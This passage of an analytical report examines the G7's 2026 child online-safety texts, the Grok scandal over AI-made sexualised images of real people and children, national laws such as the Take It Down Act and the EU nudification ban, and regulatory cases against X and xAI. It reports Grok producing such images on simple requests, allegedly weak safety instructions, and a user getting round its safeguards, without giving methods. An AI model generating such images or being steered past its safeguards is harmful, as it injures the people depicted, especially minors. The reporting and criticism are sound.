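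OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*, published earlier in June, proposed an international institute on young people's safety with AI and nine principles for companies. Several of the principles are stricter than anything in the Leaders' Call. Companies would estimate users' ages and apply protective settings whenever they were unsure. They would assess the risks to young people every year, submit to independent audits and stop showing minors privacy-invasive targeted advertising. OpenAI also wanted laws that let governments check and enforce compliance.

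One of the nine principles is directly relevant to the Grok scandal. OpenAI wants companies to design their systems not to generate unsafe content for children, including graphic sexual material. It also calls for clear procedures against exploitation and sexually exploitative content. The principle is mainly about what young users see, so it would not fully protect a child whose photograph an adult gives to an image generator. But it does place part of the responsibility on the design of the system, whereas the leaders' "must" applies only to platforms.

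OpenAI has its own interests here. It already had parental controls and a system for predicting users' ages, so common rules would cost it less than they would cost a competitor that had neither. The institute it proposes would share research and guidance, but OpenAI did not ask for it to have powers over companies. Lehane also argued against restricting access, telling an audience in Paris that "You can't do literacy by banning books". The comparison is weak because, unlike a book, a chatbot can adapt its replies to a lonely child.

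Even so, the document undermines one excuse for the Call's mildness, that annual risk assessments and outside audits were unacceptable to the whole industry. One of the industry's largest companies had publicly asked for both two weeks or less before the summit.

### What campaigners wanted, and what they got

Two days before the Call, 95 young people from 19 countries published a manifesto on AI. They asked leaders to protect their education, mental health and social well-being, and argued that safeguards "cannot be left solely to the companies developing these tools", according to AFP's *Campaigners urge G7 chiefs to protect children from AI risks* (2026). The manifesto came from iRAISE, an international coalition that the Paris Peace Forum runs with the campaign group everyone.AI.

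The organisers presented it in Paris under the official label of France's G7 presidency. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *Protecting Children in the Age of AI* (2026), two French officials working on the subject, Le Hénanff and the high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, were due to speak, and the guests included representatives of OpenAI, Google, Apple and UNICEF. The summit opened the same day, so the young people had little chance of changing a text that officials had been negotiating for weeks.

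The coalition also published a review of research on how generative AI affects children, led by the neuroscientist Mathilde Cerioli and the cognitive scientist Daniel Hipp. The review calls on G7 countries to adapt their AI policies to the stages of child development. It highlights risks such as emotional dependency and chatbots replacing human relationships. It also cites a finding that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, though this figure doesn't measure whether the advice helps or harms them.

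The Call reflects little of this. Apart from repeated references to "age-appropriate" services, the leaders don't distinguish between a 6-year-old and a 17-year-old, and they don't mention emotional dependency. They do commit to supporting research on the benefits and risks of AI for children, which may in time produce better evidence than surveys of how many teenagers use AI.

Before the summit, Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for AI, said governments should be "getting companies to evaluate the models" before children could use them. Von der Leyen, speaking about advanced AI models in general, compared testing them before release to testing aeroplanes and medical devices. The leaders wrote only that policymaking "benefits from" impartial evaluations and common standards. They did not say that companies should evaluate models before releasing them.

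The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's digital rights, gave a mixed verdict on the day. In *Test for G7 leaders will be holding tech firms accountable*, its executive director, Leanda Barrington-Leach, welcomed the call for technology to be safe and age-appropriate "by design and default". But the foundation objected to the emphasis on digital literacy, parental controls and removing content after the fact. It said this emphasis bore "the fingerprints of an industry" that would rather avoid accountability than redesign its products.

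The text supports much of this objection. It mentions parental controls four times, and these depend on parents having the time and knowledge to use them. The leaders use the word "must" only once, about images that already exist.

The suggestion that the industry shaped the text is harder to support. Parental controls were already in the French programme of 3 February, months before the lunch, and governments have their own reasons to like them, since they are popular, cheap and compatible with every member's laws. 5Rights also gives the leaders too much credit when it says they called for companies "to be held accountable". The word "accountability" appears once in the Call, in a passage about evidence and research.

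Barrington-Leach was most critical of the lunch. She found it "concerning" that the leaders had invited technology executives, whose business model in her view depended on exploiting children, to a "cosy lunch" about both growth and child safety. Governments do have to talk to the companies whose products they want to change, so her complaint is stronger as a criticism of the guest list and the outcome. The Japanese account names no children's organisation among the participants, and no public commitment followed.

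5Rights wants governments to require proof that digital products are safe for children before they reach the market, as they do for toys. Proving this would be difficult for chatbots, because their replies vary with each conversation and change with every update. Testing for the misuse that caused the outcry in January would be much easier. Reuters journalists exposed the weakness in Grok with 55 requests, and a company could run a similar test on an image generator before every release. Three weeks after Evian, more than 100 organisations, including Save the Children and Amnesty International, made the same demand in a joint statement to governments, according to 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children*.

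### Was a modest text worth having?

The best argument for the Call is that the United States agreed to it. Barrington-Leach had told AFP that child protection was "the only area where the US can be convinced to sign up" to a statement that there must be oversight and rules. She said companies rarely oppose safeguards for children in public because it looks very bad for them. American support matters more here than on most subjects, since many of the largest AI companies and social networks are American.

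France had little reason to expect more. CP24 reported that after the Paris meeting, Le Hénanff called it "highly ambitious" to hope for very precise and robust actions from Washington, though she was speaking about AI's energy use. The University of Sheffield's article suggests that the Trump administration's scepticism towards international rules made other leaders reluctant to push for coordinated regulation. That is plausible, but it understates the other members' responsibility. Japan has tended to prefer voluntary approaches, according to *G7 France*, and the EU could regulate platforms without the G7.

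The same publication argues that a common position was valuable because national rules differed so much. Britain already legally required platforms to protect children, while the US Congress was still debating a bill with large loopholes for the industry. A shared text gives people a standard for judging governments with weaker rules, though it cannot remove the differences between countries. It also makes it a little harder for the United States to drop the subject when it takes over the G7 presidency in 2027.

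The cost is that companies can treat a modest text as the most that governments expect of them.

France had options besides a weak text with the United States or no text at all. In Evian, it could have sought one text for everyone and a stronger one for the governments willing to accept limits on attention-driven feeds or tests for image generators. G7 members had split in this way at the 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, where five of them and the EU endorsed a charter on plastic waste in the oceans without the United States and Japan.

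## What does the law in G7 countries require, and has it been enforced against Grok?

All G7 countries have laws against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but they differ on AI-made images, sexual deepfakes of adults and the software that produces them. The EU has gone furthest. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate CSAM or fake nudes of real people. In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request. Authorities in Brussels, Dublin, London and Paris were investigating Grok's images before Macron spoke in Delhi. In early December, the European Commission had not yet ruled on X. The British regulator Ofcom had made no finding in its latest update, and the Paris case was with investigating judges.

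### What each country's law covers

Criminal law mainly applies to people who make or share an image, and platform law to the company that hosts it. When the Grok scandal broke in January, few laws dealt with the company whose software made the image. The table covers all three kinds of law. For Canada and Japan, it shows the law as it stood then.

| | AI-made CSAM | Sexual deepfakes of adults | Nudification tools | Removal by platforms |
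|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Members must criminalise realistic images | Members must criminalise harmful sharing by June 2027 | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Promptly after a notice; no fixed number of hours |
| United Kingdom | A crime to make, share or possess | A crime to share since 2024 and to create since February 2026 | Government announced a ban in December 2025 | "Swiftly", once the platform knows |
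| United States (federal) | A crime if it shows an identifiable child; mainly obscenity law for invented children | A crime to publish since May 2025 | No ban in the Take It Down Act | 48 hours after a valid request, since May 2026 |
| Canada | A crime, even if the child does not exist | Existing offence covered real recordings; a bill of December 2025 added deepfakes | No specific ban | No general federal deadline |
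| Japan | Law protects real children; fakes are a grey area | No dedicated offence; prosecutors used obscenity and defamation law | No specific ban | Large platforms must answer requests, normally within seven days |

Countries disagree about whether CSAM has to involve a real child. British law has covered "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs, since 1994. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that Congress could not ban virtual images just because they resembled child pornography, so US prosecutors mostly rely on obscenity law when the child is invented. In Japan, it was unclear whether the law covered even fake nudes of real children, and Tottori prefecture banned such images by local ordinance in 2025.

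It is harder to tell whether Grok's images are sexual enough to be illegal. American and EU definitions of CSAM centre on sexually explicit conduct and sexual organs. Many of the pictures behind the outcry showed girls in bikinis, and these would often fall outside those definitions, even when the request was degrading. British law is broader. It bans "indecent" images of children and treats a fake picture of an adult in underwear as an intimate image.

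Protection for adults still varies within the EU. In France, publishing a sexual deepfake without consent carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to prosecutors cited in ma.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. In Italy, spreading deceptive AI fakes that cause unjust harm has carried one to five years in prison since October 2025. Germany had no dedicated offence when the scandal broke. The June 2027 deadline in the table comes from a 2024 EU directive on violence against women.

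Britain changed its law fastest. Parliament made it a crime in 2025 to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, but the government did not bring the offence into force until early February 2026, after the outcry and before the Delhi speech. A separate British bill, introduced in 2025, dealt with AI tools designed to make CSAM. Ministers later added a way for authorised testers to check whether ordinary AI models can produce CSAM. Without that authorisation, a company risks committing a crime if it produces CSAM while testing its own image generator.

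### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, nine months before Macron's pledge. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate, and the House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2. The sponsors' best-known example was Elliston Berry, a Texas girl who was 14 when a classmate made fake nudes of her that stayed on Snapchat for months.

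The Act has two parts. The first makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers both real images and realistic fakes, which the Act calls "digital forgeries". The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. These provisions took effect immediately.

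The second part gave platforms a year to set up a removal system. Since 19 May 2026, victims or their representatives have been able to send a platform a signed request identifying the image. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and delete identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

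The removal duty began ten days before the G7 ministers met in Paris. By the time the leaders at Evian called for these images to be removed, American platforms were already legally required to remove them, but only after someone complained.

A victim can't request removal of an image she has never seen, and a post can spread within minutes, long before the 48-hour deadline. Still, the deadline is an improvement on January, when X left some images of children online for at least a week.

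The Act has gaps when applied to Grok's images. It covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so most bikini pictures fall outside it. The removal duty applies to services that mainly host material from their users, which include X but probably not Grok's own website and app. The criminal provisions punish publishing an image, not making one. When Grok's account automatically posted a picture that a user had requested, it is unclear whether the user or the company "knowingly published" it.

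Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation made the opposite objection, that the Act would lead platforms to remove too much. Platforms have two days to decide and are legally protected if they delete something in good faith, so they have little reason to defend a lawful picture against a false complaint. This is a weakness, since the Act doesn't penalize people who abuse the system. Giving the person who posted the image a right of appeal would reduce the problem without slowing removal.

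### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU added its ban to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law meant mainly to simplify and postpone other parts of the Act. The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*, about six weeks before sexualised images flooded X. Members of the European Parliament called for the ban in their March 2026 amendments, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Spain's government also pressed for it.

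The EU's ban on AI "nudifier" apps took shape after Macron's speech, but through the EU's own lawmaking, not the G7. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) presents it as a response to the outrage over Grok. The European Parliament and EU governments reached a deal on 7 May, three weeks before the G7 ministers met. The EU signed the law on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The ban applies from 2 December.

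*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the two main provisions. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in "sexually explicit activities", without explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. For CSAM, consent is irrelevant and the child does not have to be identifiable.

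Nobody may sell, supply, put into service or use such systems in the EU. Whether the ban covers Grok depends on when a general image generator counts as such a system, since its makers can say that they built it for other purposes. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) lists three prohibited acts under the May deal: supplying a system intended to make such content, supplying one without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, and using a system to make it.

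The second of these is new and could be far-reaching, because a company can break the law by releasing an image generator with poor safeguards, even if it never advertised the tool for undressing people. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of what the EU expects. Neither G7 text placed this responsibility on AI developers.

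Michael McNamara, who helped to lead Parliament's work on the omnibus, called the result "an outright ban" in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. That description fits the rule for dedicated nudification apps, but for general tools the rule is closer to a safety standard whose strength depends on what counts as "reasonable". A generator that complies with most abusive requests, as Grok did in Reuters' test, would be hard to defend. It is less obvious how regulators should treat one that fails once in 10,000 attempts, which could still mean hundreds of images a day on a popular service.

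The Commission has published draft guidelines on these questions and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they had its final advice. The guidelines could also settle how the ban applies to swimwear. As the ban is written, many of Grok's pictures from January would probably be legal to generate, because a fake picture of a woman in a bikini does not show her intimate parts.

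Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and individuals can complain to them or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would face national criminal law rather than a fine under the Act.

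On the first day, the Commission used a second law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they had assessed the risks of nudification apps on their services and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. App stores are a sensible place to start because people often find these tools there and a few companies run the stores. A request for information is not an accusation of a breach, though.

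A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The threat of a fine was not enough to make most of these sites withdraw from Europe in advance, though it is too soon to call the ban a failure. Small operators based outside the EU may have no EU assets to seize, so action by search engines, app stores and payment companies may matter more than fines.

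Some national authorities are not ready either. In late November, 81 MEPs warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). None of the three is a G7 member, but an operator could look for the country with the weakest supervision.

Since 2 December, providers of generative AI that was on the EU market before August have also had to mark its output as AI-generated in machine-readable form, or risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. At Evian, the G7 leaders had only supported the industry's efforts on such marking.

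### The cases against X and xAI

No one can be punished under the new EU ban for images made in January, so the cases over Grok rest on older laws about platforms, personal data, consumer protection and crime.

| Authority | Law | Start of the Grok case | Last reported step | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 26 January | No decision by 3 December | 6% of worldwide turnover |
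| Irish Data Protection Commission | EU data protection law (GDPR) | 17 February | Inquiry opened | €20 million or 4% |
| Paris prosecutor | French criminal law | 2 January | Judges took over in May | Depends on the offence |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | 12 January | No finding by 14 October | £18 million or 10% |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | UK data protection law | 3 February | Investigation opened | £17.5 million or 4% |
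| Virginia and Oregon | State law | 23 November | Lawsuits filed | Depends on the claims |

On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened formal proceedings. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission is examining whether X met these requirements for Grok.

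X's three annual risk reports do not assess Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. She argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or a related system. One report classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item", and the reports treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access to the platform.

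Vergnolle considers the case a test of the whole DSA. She argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the Act over CSAM, where illegality is least in doubt, it will struggle to enforce it against disinformation or addictive design. She is right that the case is important, but the illegality is less clear than she suggests. She describes the estimated 23,000 images as CSAM, whereas the estimate used a much wider definition that includes swimwear. Still, the Commission does not have to prove that every image was illegal, because X's duties also cover risks to minors and gender-based violence.

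The Commission has fined X only once under the DSA, €120 million in December 2025, for breaches involving its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not for Grok's images. Lecourrier.vn's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported that on 15 July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposals for correcting those breaches. Better data access could help researchers count Grok's images in future, but this settlement leaves the Grok case open.

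Ireland's data protection authority leads for the EU because X has its European base in Dublin. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's data in this way, and whether it built in protections and assessed the risks first. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is asking similar questions about both X and xAI.

Data protection law may suit Grok's images better than the laws on sexual content do. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so altering it needs a legal basis whether the result shows the person naked, in a bikini or fully clothed. Authorities therefore do not have to decide whether a picture is sexual enough to be a crime. They can also examine how a company designed its product. However, large cases under the GDPR often take years.

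The French case is the only criminal one in the table. Paris prosecutors were already investigating X in July 2025, before the scandal, over alleged manipulation of its algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data. On 2 January 2026 two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel, reported thousands of sexual deepfakes made with Grok, and prosecutors added them to the investigation.

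French police and the EU police agency Europol searched X's Paris office on 3 February, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported on 7 May that investigating judges were taking over the case. The suspected offences now included complicity in distributing child pornography and the creation of sexual deepfakes by Grok.

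The prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. In France this step requires serious or consistent evidence against a suspect, but it is neither a conviction nor a decision to hold a trial. The judges can summon Musk and issue a warrant if he does not appear. Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that in late August Johanna Brousse, head of the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book due out on 2 September.

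Musk denied the original accusations in July 2025 and called the investigation "politically motivated". That was before the sexualised images, so his denial does not address the later allegations. But a prosecutor who publishes a book about her struggle with a suspect during a live case makes the accusation of bias easier to repeat. So does the breadth of the case, which also covers the promotion of far-right content and Holocaust denial by Grok. Holocaust denial is a crime in France but protected speech in the United States.

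The UK regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. When X announced restrictions on the Grok account, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but kept the case open. In February and March, its researchers tested X and Grok from Ofcom-managed accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Online Safety Act does not cover every AI chatbot, because it mainly regulates services on which users share content with each other. Ofcom could therefore investigate the images that Grok posted on X, but not the creation of images in Grok's separate app or website. The ICO can examine xAI because data protection law has no such limit. In mid-February, before Macron's speech, the British government promised to bring all chatbots under the rules on illegal content.

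On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation into X. It stopped pursuing the duties that protect child users from harmful content, after X fixed a fault in its age checks that Ofcom had raised. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the fault let some accounts without a verified age see pornography under specific conditions. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation. The case still covers images of child abuse, which fall under the duties on illegal content.

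The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that "investigative findings" showed Grok still producing sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented. This almost certainly refers to a test by Reuters journalists in January, although the wording makes it sound like an Ofcom finding from October. Ofcom has made no finding on Grok's images. If it concludes that X probably broke the law, it must publish a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one.

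Ofcom's strongest power is to ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers cut off a service. It can do so only while a breach continues, as Oliver Griffiths, its head of online safety, told a parliamentary committee in October. In *Online Safety Act*, Griffiths (2026) suggested letting Ofcom order a company to take interim action in urgent cases. That power would have been useful in the first week of January, when Grok was posting hundreds of thousands of images a day.

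The rules for platforms are getting stricter. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later told xAI to stop creating and distributing the images. Later that month, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI demanding stronger protections.

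Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar lawsuits against SpaceX and X Corp. on 23 November. SpaceX became responsible for Grok when it bought xAI in February. The states accuse Grok's makers of ignoring industry safety standards and deliberately choosing weak safeguards to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Wired report.

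Two of the allegations concern children directly. Grok's safety instructions allegedly included a presumption of good faith and a statement that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. This is a reckless rule for an image generator, even though the words can describe adults, because a mistake can produce CSAM. The states also allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the US centre that collects reports of child abuse material, and that the centre could not act on 90% of them. If this is true, xAI's reports did little to help investigators find victims or offenders.

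These lawsuits could test an important limit of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. The company's own software made Grok's images, so the states have a good argument that the protection does not apply. X can reply that users asked for the images. No G7 text can settle that question, which American courts will have to decide.

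### How the company has responded

xAI has mostly blamed users, both in court and in public statements. In July 2026 it sued a user whom it accused of getting round Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). The lawsuit does not address the main complaint about January, when simple requests were enough. It may still deter some people, and users who deliberately defeat safeguards do deserve blame.

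Documents cited by Vergnolle raise doubts about how seriously the company took the problem beforehand. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, and by one estimate Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. Team size is a crude measure because engineers elsewhere in a company can also work on safety, but a team that small could hardly have tested each new image feature properly.

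In a filing to investors before its stock market listing, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The figure suggests that the company considered the cases a serious financial risk even though regulators had not yet fined it over the images, but it is not an admission of guilt.

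### Why Washington objects to European rules

The Trump administration has two main objections to Europe's platform laws. It argues that they restrict speech, including Americans' speech, because a company facing large European fines may remove lawful posts everywhere. It also argues that they burden innovation and work like a tariff on American companies, which own most of the largest platforms.

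The administration has acted on these objections. In December 2025, after the €120 million fine on X, it threatened trade measures against European service companies and barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. The five included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. A month later, Ahmed's organisation published the best-known estimate of how many images of children Grok had produced.

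Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US has also announced it will join Musk's legal challenge to the fine. Its involvement, though legitimate, may make it politically harder for the Commission to issue a second decision against X, this time over Grok.

The European answer is that companies must follow local law wherever they do business, as European companies do in the United States. The Commission has also used the DSA against Chinese-owned services such as TikTok, AliExpress and Temu, and companies can challenge its decisions in EU courts. When the nudification ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, defended it by saying that taking content down after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

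The American free-speech objection is worth taking seriously for much of the DSA, because platforms have to reduce loosely defined risks to public debate, and a cautious company might delete legitimate opinions to satisfy a regulator. The objection is much weaker for fake nudes of real people. Trump signed a law that makes publishing them a crime and requires platforms to remove them, and his December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

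Governments disagree mainly about when the law should step in over these images. The US federal government punishes the person who publishes an image and requires the platform to remove it afterwards. The EU now also requires the AI developer to prevent such images. Virginia and Oregon differ from the White House on this and are asking courts to hold a developer responsible for weak safeguards, much as the EU ban does.

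## What has the G7 done since the summit?

The G7's main follow-up to Evian was an online meeting of its digital ministers on 20 October 2026. France proposed an international platform for research on the risks young people face online, but talks on its launch have yet to take place. Privacy regulators had been more specific in June, when they set out how age checks should treat users' data. The leaders wanted progress assessed by the end of the year but did not say how to measure it. The United States takes over the presidency in January 2027.

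### What the regulators agreed in June

On 23 June, six days after the summit, the OECD held a roundtable in Paris on children's safety online with the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares and coordinates their policies. The event carried the official label of France's G7 presidency. It aimed to bring together privacy regulators and online safety regulators, according to the OECD's *Regulatory co-operation for safer childhoods online* (2026). Both kinds of regulator may oversee a company that has to check its users' ages.

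Britain's Ofcom and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took part, Figueiredo (2026) reported for the news service MLex, as did Canada's privacy commissioner, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Participants warned that differing national rules could weaken enforcement, raise companies' costs and leave some children less protected than others. That is true, but seeking common rules can also weaken or delay protections. The G7's own texts show how far governments may have to lower their demands to reach agreement, and Australia could test a strict age limit only because it did not wait for others.

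The OECD's description of the roundtable mentions no joint text. Child Helpline International's *Safer Digital Environments for Children* (2026), an audience member's account, quotes the OECD's deputy secretary-general as saying that "the train has left the station, and the harm is done". Another speaker said that protecting minors was compatible with protecting privacy, and that anyone who disagreed either had an unsafe business or was unwilling to invest in children's safety. This is unfair to critics such as the French Constitutional Council, which has no commercial interest and struck down the ban for under-15s partly on privacy grounds.

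The G7's data protection authorities took the privacy risk more seriously when they met in Paris on 25 and 26 June. They adopted a declaration on age checks and a paper on children's privacy and connected home devices, according to the CNIL's *Emerging technologies and the protection of children* (2026).

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement for Privacy-Preserving Age Assurance* (2026) accepts age checks only in "specific contexts", such as when less intrusive measures would not reduce a risk as well, or when national law bars children from a service or content. It warns that "indiscriminate use" of the technology could seriously endanger people's rights.

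The authorities' most practical demands concern data. A company should collect and keep only what it needs to establish a user's age. It should not use the check to identify, track or profile anyone, or use the result for any other purpose. For example, a pornography site should not tell advertisers that a visitor has been confirmed as an adult. The authorities also want methods that are accurate and proportionate. Like the ministers in May, they do not explicitly rule out letting users declare their own age.

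Less than four weeks later, the French Parliament passed its ban without any such limits on how platforms could check ages, and in August the Constitutional Council objected to that omission. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, had chaired the meeting, so the advice was easily available to French lawmakers.

The authorities also discussed AI-made intimate images, "notably" of children. Their *Communiqué* (2026) mentions the need for AI developers to take measures "to prevent the generation of such content". Such measures would address the cause of the Grok scandal more directly than the leaders' demand that platforms detect and remove images. However, the authorities only "take note" that some of them have reminded developers of this need and taken enforcement action. The communiqué does not make this a joint policy, and it names no company.

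Some authorities advise parents to share fewer pictures of their children, especially on public profiles. That would leave strangers with fewer photographs to alter, but it would not have helped the teenagers in the Grok case who had posted the pictures themselves.

A Japanese project may prove more useful. Japan's data protection authority has set up a repository of G7 authorities' public enforcement cases, where a regulator investigating an image generator could see how others have dealt with similar products. Shared experience in applying privacy law would be valuable because it already covers Grok's bikini pictures, while many criminal laws do not.

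### The ministers' meeting of 20 October

France's minister for AI and digital affairs chaired the October meeting, whose agenda was AI security and the protection of minors. The fullest account, 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (2026), draws on a summary and translation that Japan's communications ministry published the day after the meeting. All G7 members, the EU and the OECD attended. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea, the five partners that had supported the Leaders' Call, joined only for the discussion of minors.

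AI security had become more pressing since the summit. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested modelling such a body on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system.

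After the ministers met, France issued a chair's statement, a host's summary that carries less weight than a declaration the members adopt together. It calls for a coordinated approach to understanding the risks of frontier models (the most capable AI systems) and sharing information about incidents. The ministers discussed a high-level group to link the G7's separate work on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, but did not decide to create one. They preferred to build on existing organisations and voluntary cooperation with developers.

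The statement describes two sets of risks. The first comes from cybersecurity problems and from unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. The second comes from misuse, such as cyberattacks and the use of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. As in the May declaration, sexual images of children are not among the examples named.

That omission matters because the ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before releasing a model, under the heading of AI security. Campaigners had asked for this kind of early safeguard for children, and the leaders had not provided it at Evian. The G7 has now discussed precautions before release against cyberattacks, but its response to fake nudes of schoolgirls is still mainly a demand for removal. Adding child abuse images to the list of risks would only partly help, because a nudification tool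 does not need a frontier model.

The main news about minors was France's proposal for a scientific platform. Japan's minister, Hisayuki Fujii, described his country's work on digital literacy for all ages, which is part of its wider response to false information and online abuse. He also promised to keep working closely with the other members. The literacy work is worthwhile, but Japan could have reported it without any G7 agreement.

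### What the scientific platform could do

The proposed body would be an "international platform for scientific cooperation" on young people's online risks. 春夏冬 reports its name and the plan to discuss its launch, but no budget, members or tasks. The French programme of 3 February gives the best indication of its purpose, which was to assess the risks minors face online. In May the ministers had said only that France would start discussions on a scientific initiative. By October, more than eight months after the French programme, the initiative had become a named proposal.

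Governments need better evidence. UNICEF's deepfake survey covered no G7 country, the counts of Grok's images of children used different definitions, and research on social media and well-being is still inconclusive.

The simplest use of a shared platform would be to set common definitions and survey questions. If researchers in every member country asked children the same question about AI-made sexual images, governments could compare the answers and repeat the survey each year to see whether the problem was growing. Brazil would be a useful partner because UNICEF's project has already surveyed children there.

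The platform could also study whether age limits work. Countries are introducing different rules at different times, so researchers could compare 14-year-olds in a country that is about to introduce a limit with those in a similar country that is not. If the two groups followed similar trends before the law and diverged afterwards, that would be evidence of the law's effect.

This only works if researchers start measuring before the law takes effect. Once a country has closed its younger teenagers' accounts, it is too late to measure how those children were doing beforehand. A platform that spends 2027 negotiating its statutes could miss the most informative period.

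Access to company data is a harder problem. Surveys can show how long teenagers think they spend on a feed, but the companies have data on how long they actually spend there and what their systems recommended. The Common Principles do not oblige any company to share this data. Without it, the platform would mostly review studies published by others, which would help ministers but would not fill the largest gap in the evidence.

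The need for more research is a poor reason to delay action on fake sexual images. Governments don't need a new study to know that image generators should not make fake nude images of children, even though scientists may disagree for years about the effects of endless scrolling.

### How could anyone judge progress by the end of the year?

Digital ministers and regulators have remained the main people dealing with children's online safety. The G7 foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November. Their statement, published by the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office as *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026), begins with long sections on Ukraine and the Middle East. The summary in 日本時事新聞's *G7外相がパリで共同宣言* (2026) highlights China's support for Russia, Chinese activity east of Taiwan and North Korea's abductions of Japanese citizens, and children's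 online safety is not among its main topics. This is weak evidence about the G7's commitment, since foreign ministers rarely deal with platform design. On the second day of the meeting, the Élysée published its Children's AI Charter, which is not a G7 text.

The leaders' deadline for assessing progress is 31 December. 春夏冬's detailed account of the October meeting describes no review of what governments or companies had done for minors since the summer, although the meeting's purpose was to follow up on both Paris and Evian.

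The G7 texts do not provide the measures needed for an assessment. The table lists some possible measures that would fit what the ministers and leaders asked for.

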